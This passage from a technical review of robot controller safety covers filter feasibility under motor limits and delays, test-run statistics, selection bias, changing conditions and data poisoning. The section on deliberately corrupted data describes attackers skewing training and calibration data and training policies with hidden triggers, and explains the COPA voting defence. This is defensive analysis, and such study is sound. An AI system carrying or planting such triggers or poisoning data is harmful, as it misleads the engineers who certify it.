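| What it returns | Verified, falsified or unknown | A probability, at most 83% with the published settings | A probability, 5% to 54% in the tests |

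### Motor limits and delays

For a safety filter, engineers must also show that an allowed command exists at every state. If the dynamics are known, the safety condition is linear in the command, so the best command always lies at a corner of the permitted range. Li and colleagues therefore check only the corners, which number 16 for a robot with four motors. If at least one corner satisfies the condition at every state in the region, the filter always has an allowed command within the motor limits.

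For a filter with a GP error bound, the best command may lie between the corners, because the bound widens as the command grows. In the earlier example with an error bound of 1.2 on the motor strength, a reverse command of 1 satisfied the condition. A range from −1.5 to 1.5 contains that command, but both corners fail the condition. A usable filter can therefore fail a corner check, but any filter that passes is feasible.

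Neither check accounts for delay. Suppose the robot on the track has no drift and a gain of 2, so the filter allows a speed of 2h. The robot starts from rest at h = 0.5, always moves at the highest speed the filter allows, and updates its command every 0.25 seconds. If each command uses the position from one update earlier, h goes from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0, then to −0.125. After 0.75 seconds the robot is 12.5 centimetres past the wall, even though the filter found an allowed command at every update and the motor delivered it.

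For this robot, the product of the gain and the update interval must be at most 1 without a delay and at most ¼ with a delay of one update. With a gain of 2, the longest safe interval falls from 0.5 to 0.125 seconds. For other robots, engineers can require enough margin to cover the total delay, as DA-CBF's theorem does for the update interval. They should use the longest delay they expect, since slow steps have longer delays than the average.

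### How many test runs are enough

Testing the finished controller requires no assumptions about the model, the certificate or the training data. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

| Clean runs | Failure rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

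Choi and colleagues recorded no failures in ten cart-pole runs, but the true failure rate could still be one in four. If one run fails, engineers need 473 runs in total to support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate.

The runs must be independent. If 299 runs took place on only ten different floors, and failures depend on the floor, engineers have in effect tested only ten cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 26 per cent than to 1 per cent. Engineers must also fix the number of runs in advance. A controller that fails in 1 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 without a failure. If engineers repeat the whole test up to five times until a set has no failures, that chance rises to 22 per cent.

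### Data that engineers have already used

The same problem arises when engineers use test runs to choose between controllers. Suppose they train 20 controllers on different selections of data, and each one fails in 10 per cent of runs. They test each controller 30 times and keep one that had no failures. If the results are independent, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one controller will pass all 30 runs. The engineers would then report, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at most 9.5 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent. That confidence level applies only to a controller they chose before the test.

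Engineers who use test results to choose among 20 controllers can correct for the selection by dividing the 5 per cent error probability among the 20. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 18 per cent for a controller with no observed failures. Alternatively, they can choose a controller and then test it on new runs. If it fails in one of those runs and they add that run to the training data, the next version also needs new test runs.

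The rule applies to every setting engineers tune. In the single-score conformal method, Ma and colleagues used 100 runs to choose the step weights and the other 900 to set the limit. The compression bounds for Pick-to-Learn are an exception, because their formula already accounts for the samples the algorithm picked.

### When conditions change

A bound on the failure rate from test runs applies to the mix of conditions in the test. If a new workplace makes no situation more than five times as common as before, a bound of 1 per cent becomes at most 5 per cent. If a tenth of the new runs take place on a wet floor that the test never included, every one of those runs might fail, so the bound becomes 10.9 per cent even if the other runs are unchanged.

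A formal proof that covers every state in a region still holds if the robot starts more often near the wall, but it no longer applies if a heavier load changes the dynamics beyond the error bound. Statistical bounds can fail in both cases.

Engineers can watch for changes in conditions during operation. With α = 0.1, about one run in ten should leave its conformal tube. If five of the first ten runs in a new building leave their tubes, the conditions have almost certainly changed, because the chance of this under the old conditions is 0.2 per cent. The robot should then return to a region or mode that engineers have verified separately.

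### Deliberately corrupted data

An attacker who can alter the data can violate the assumptions behind these checks without leaving obvious errors. For example, the 24 measurements of the drift gave an error bound of 0.2. If an attacker lowers ten of them by 0.5, which is two standard deviations of the noise, the estimate falls by 0.2, as much as the error bound allows, while the GP's standard deviation stays the same.

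Calibration data are just as vulnerable to tampering. If an attacker swaps the 50 runs with the largest errors, out of 1,000, for runs that show no error, actual coverage drops from the nominal 90 per cent to about 85 per cent. Attackers can also train a policy to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. A test of 299 clean runs gives no evidence of how the policy responds to the trigger if none of the runs contained it.

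In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first framework for certifying offline reinforcement learning against poisoned data. It assigns each trajectory to a group using a fixed function of the trajectory's content, trains a separate policy on each group, and has the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one trajectory can therefore affect only one group. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

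If an attacker makes K changes to the training data, at most K policies differ. Each of these can move one vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so the result is certain to stay the same if the lead is greater than 2K. Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to continue. The lead is 20, so the decision to brake withstands nine changes, or four replaced trajectories, since each replacement is a removal and an addition. The drawback is that each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

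Two variants add up the votes over several recent states, assuming that the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. Wu and colleagues report that this can improve the certificates significantly. The assumption fails at moments such as an emergency stop, when the earlier votes favour driving on. Wu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the total reward under poisoning.

COPA's certificate for a single action guarantees that poisoning does not change the action. It does not guarantee that the action is safe, since the policies could choose a dangerous action even with clean data. COPA also requires a finite list of actions, but many robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

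Data selection can undermine this defence. If engineers rank all trajectories together, one poisoned trajectory can change which others they keep, and so affect many groups. They should divide the data first and then select within each group, without using information from the other groups.

The 2026 audit by Haroon and Fleming, though not a response to poisoning, gives a guarantee that holds even if an attacker wrote part of the dataset beforehand, as long as the attacker cannot influence the random draw or the labels. The unsafe share that the audit permits could still consist entirely of malicious trajectories.

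### The evidence for each claim

None of these forms of evidence can replace another. The Swimmer policy, for example, was unsafe even though its training data met the limit on unsafe trajectories. The table lists the evidence engineers need for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate enough | An error bound for the selected data, with justified limits on the noise and the unknown function, and fresh measurements where the robot will operate | Whether the certificate is valid and the filter has an allowed command |
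| The certificate is valid | A proof at every state in the region that includes the error bound, the motor limits and a reserve for delays | Whether the real robot meets the assumptions of the proof |
| The training set is clean | A correct label for every trajectory, or an audit of a random sample drawn after engineers have fixed the selection rule | How the trained policy behaves |
| The policy is safe | Enough independent runs of the finished controller, under the conditions of use and with no role in selection or tuning | Failures rarer than the bound, hidden triggers and new conditions |
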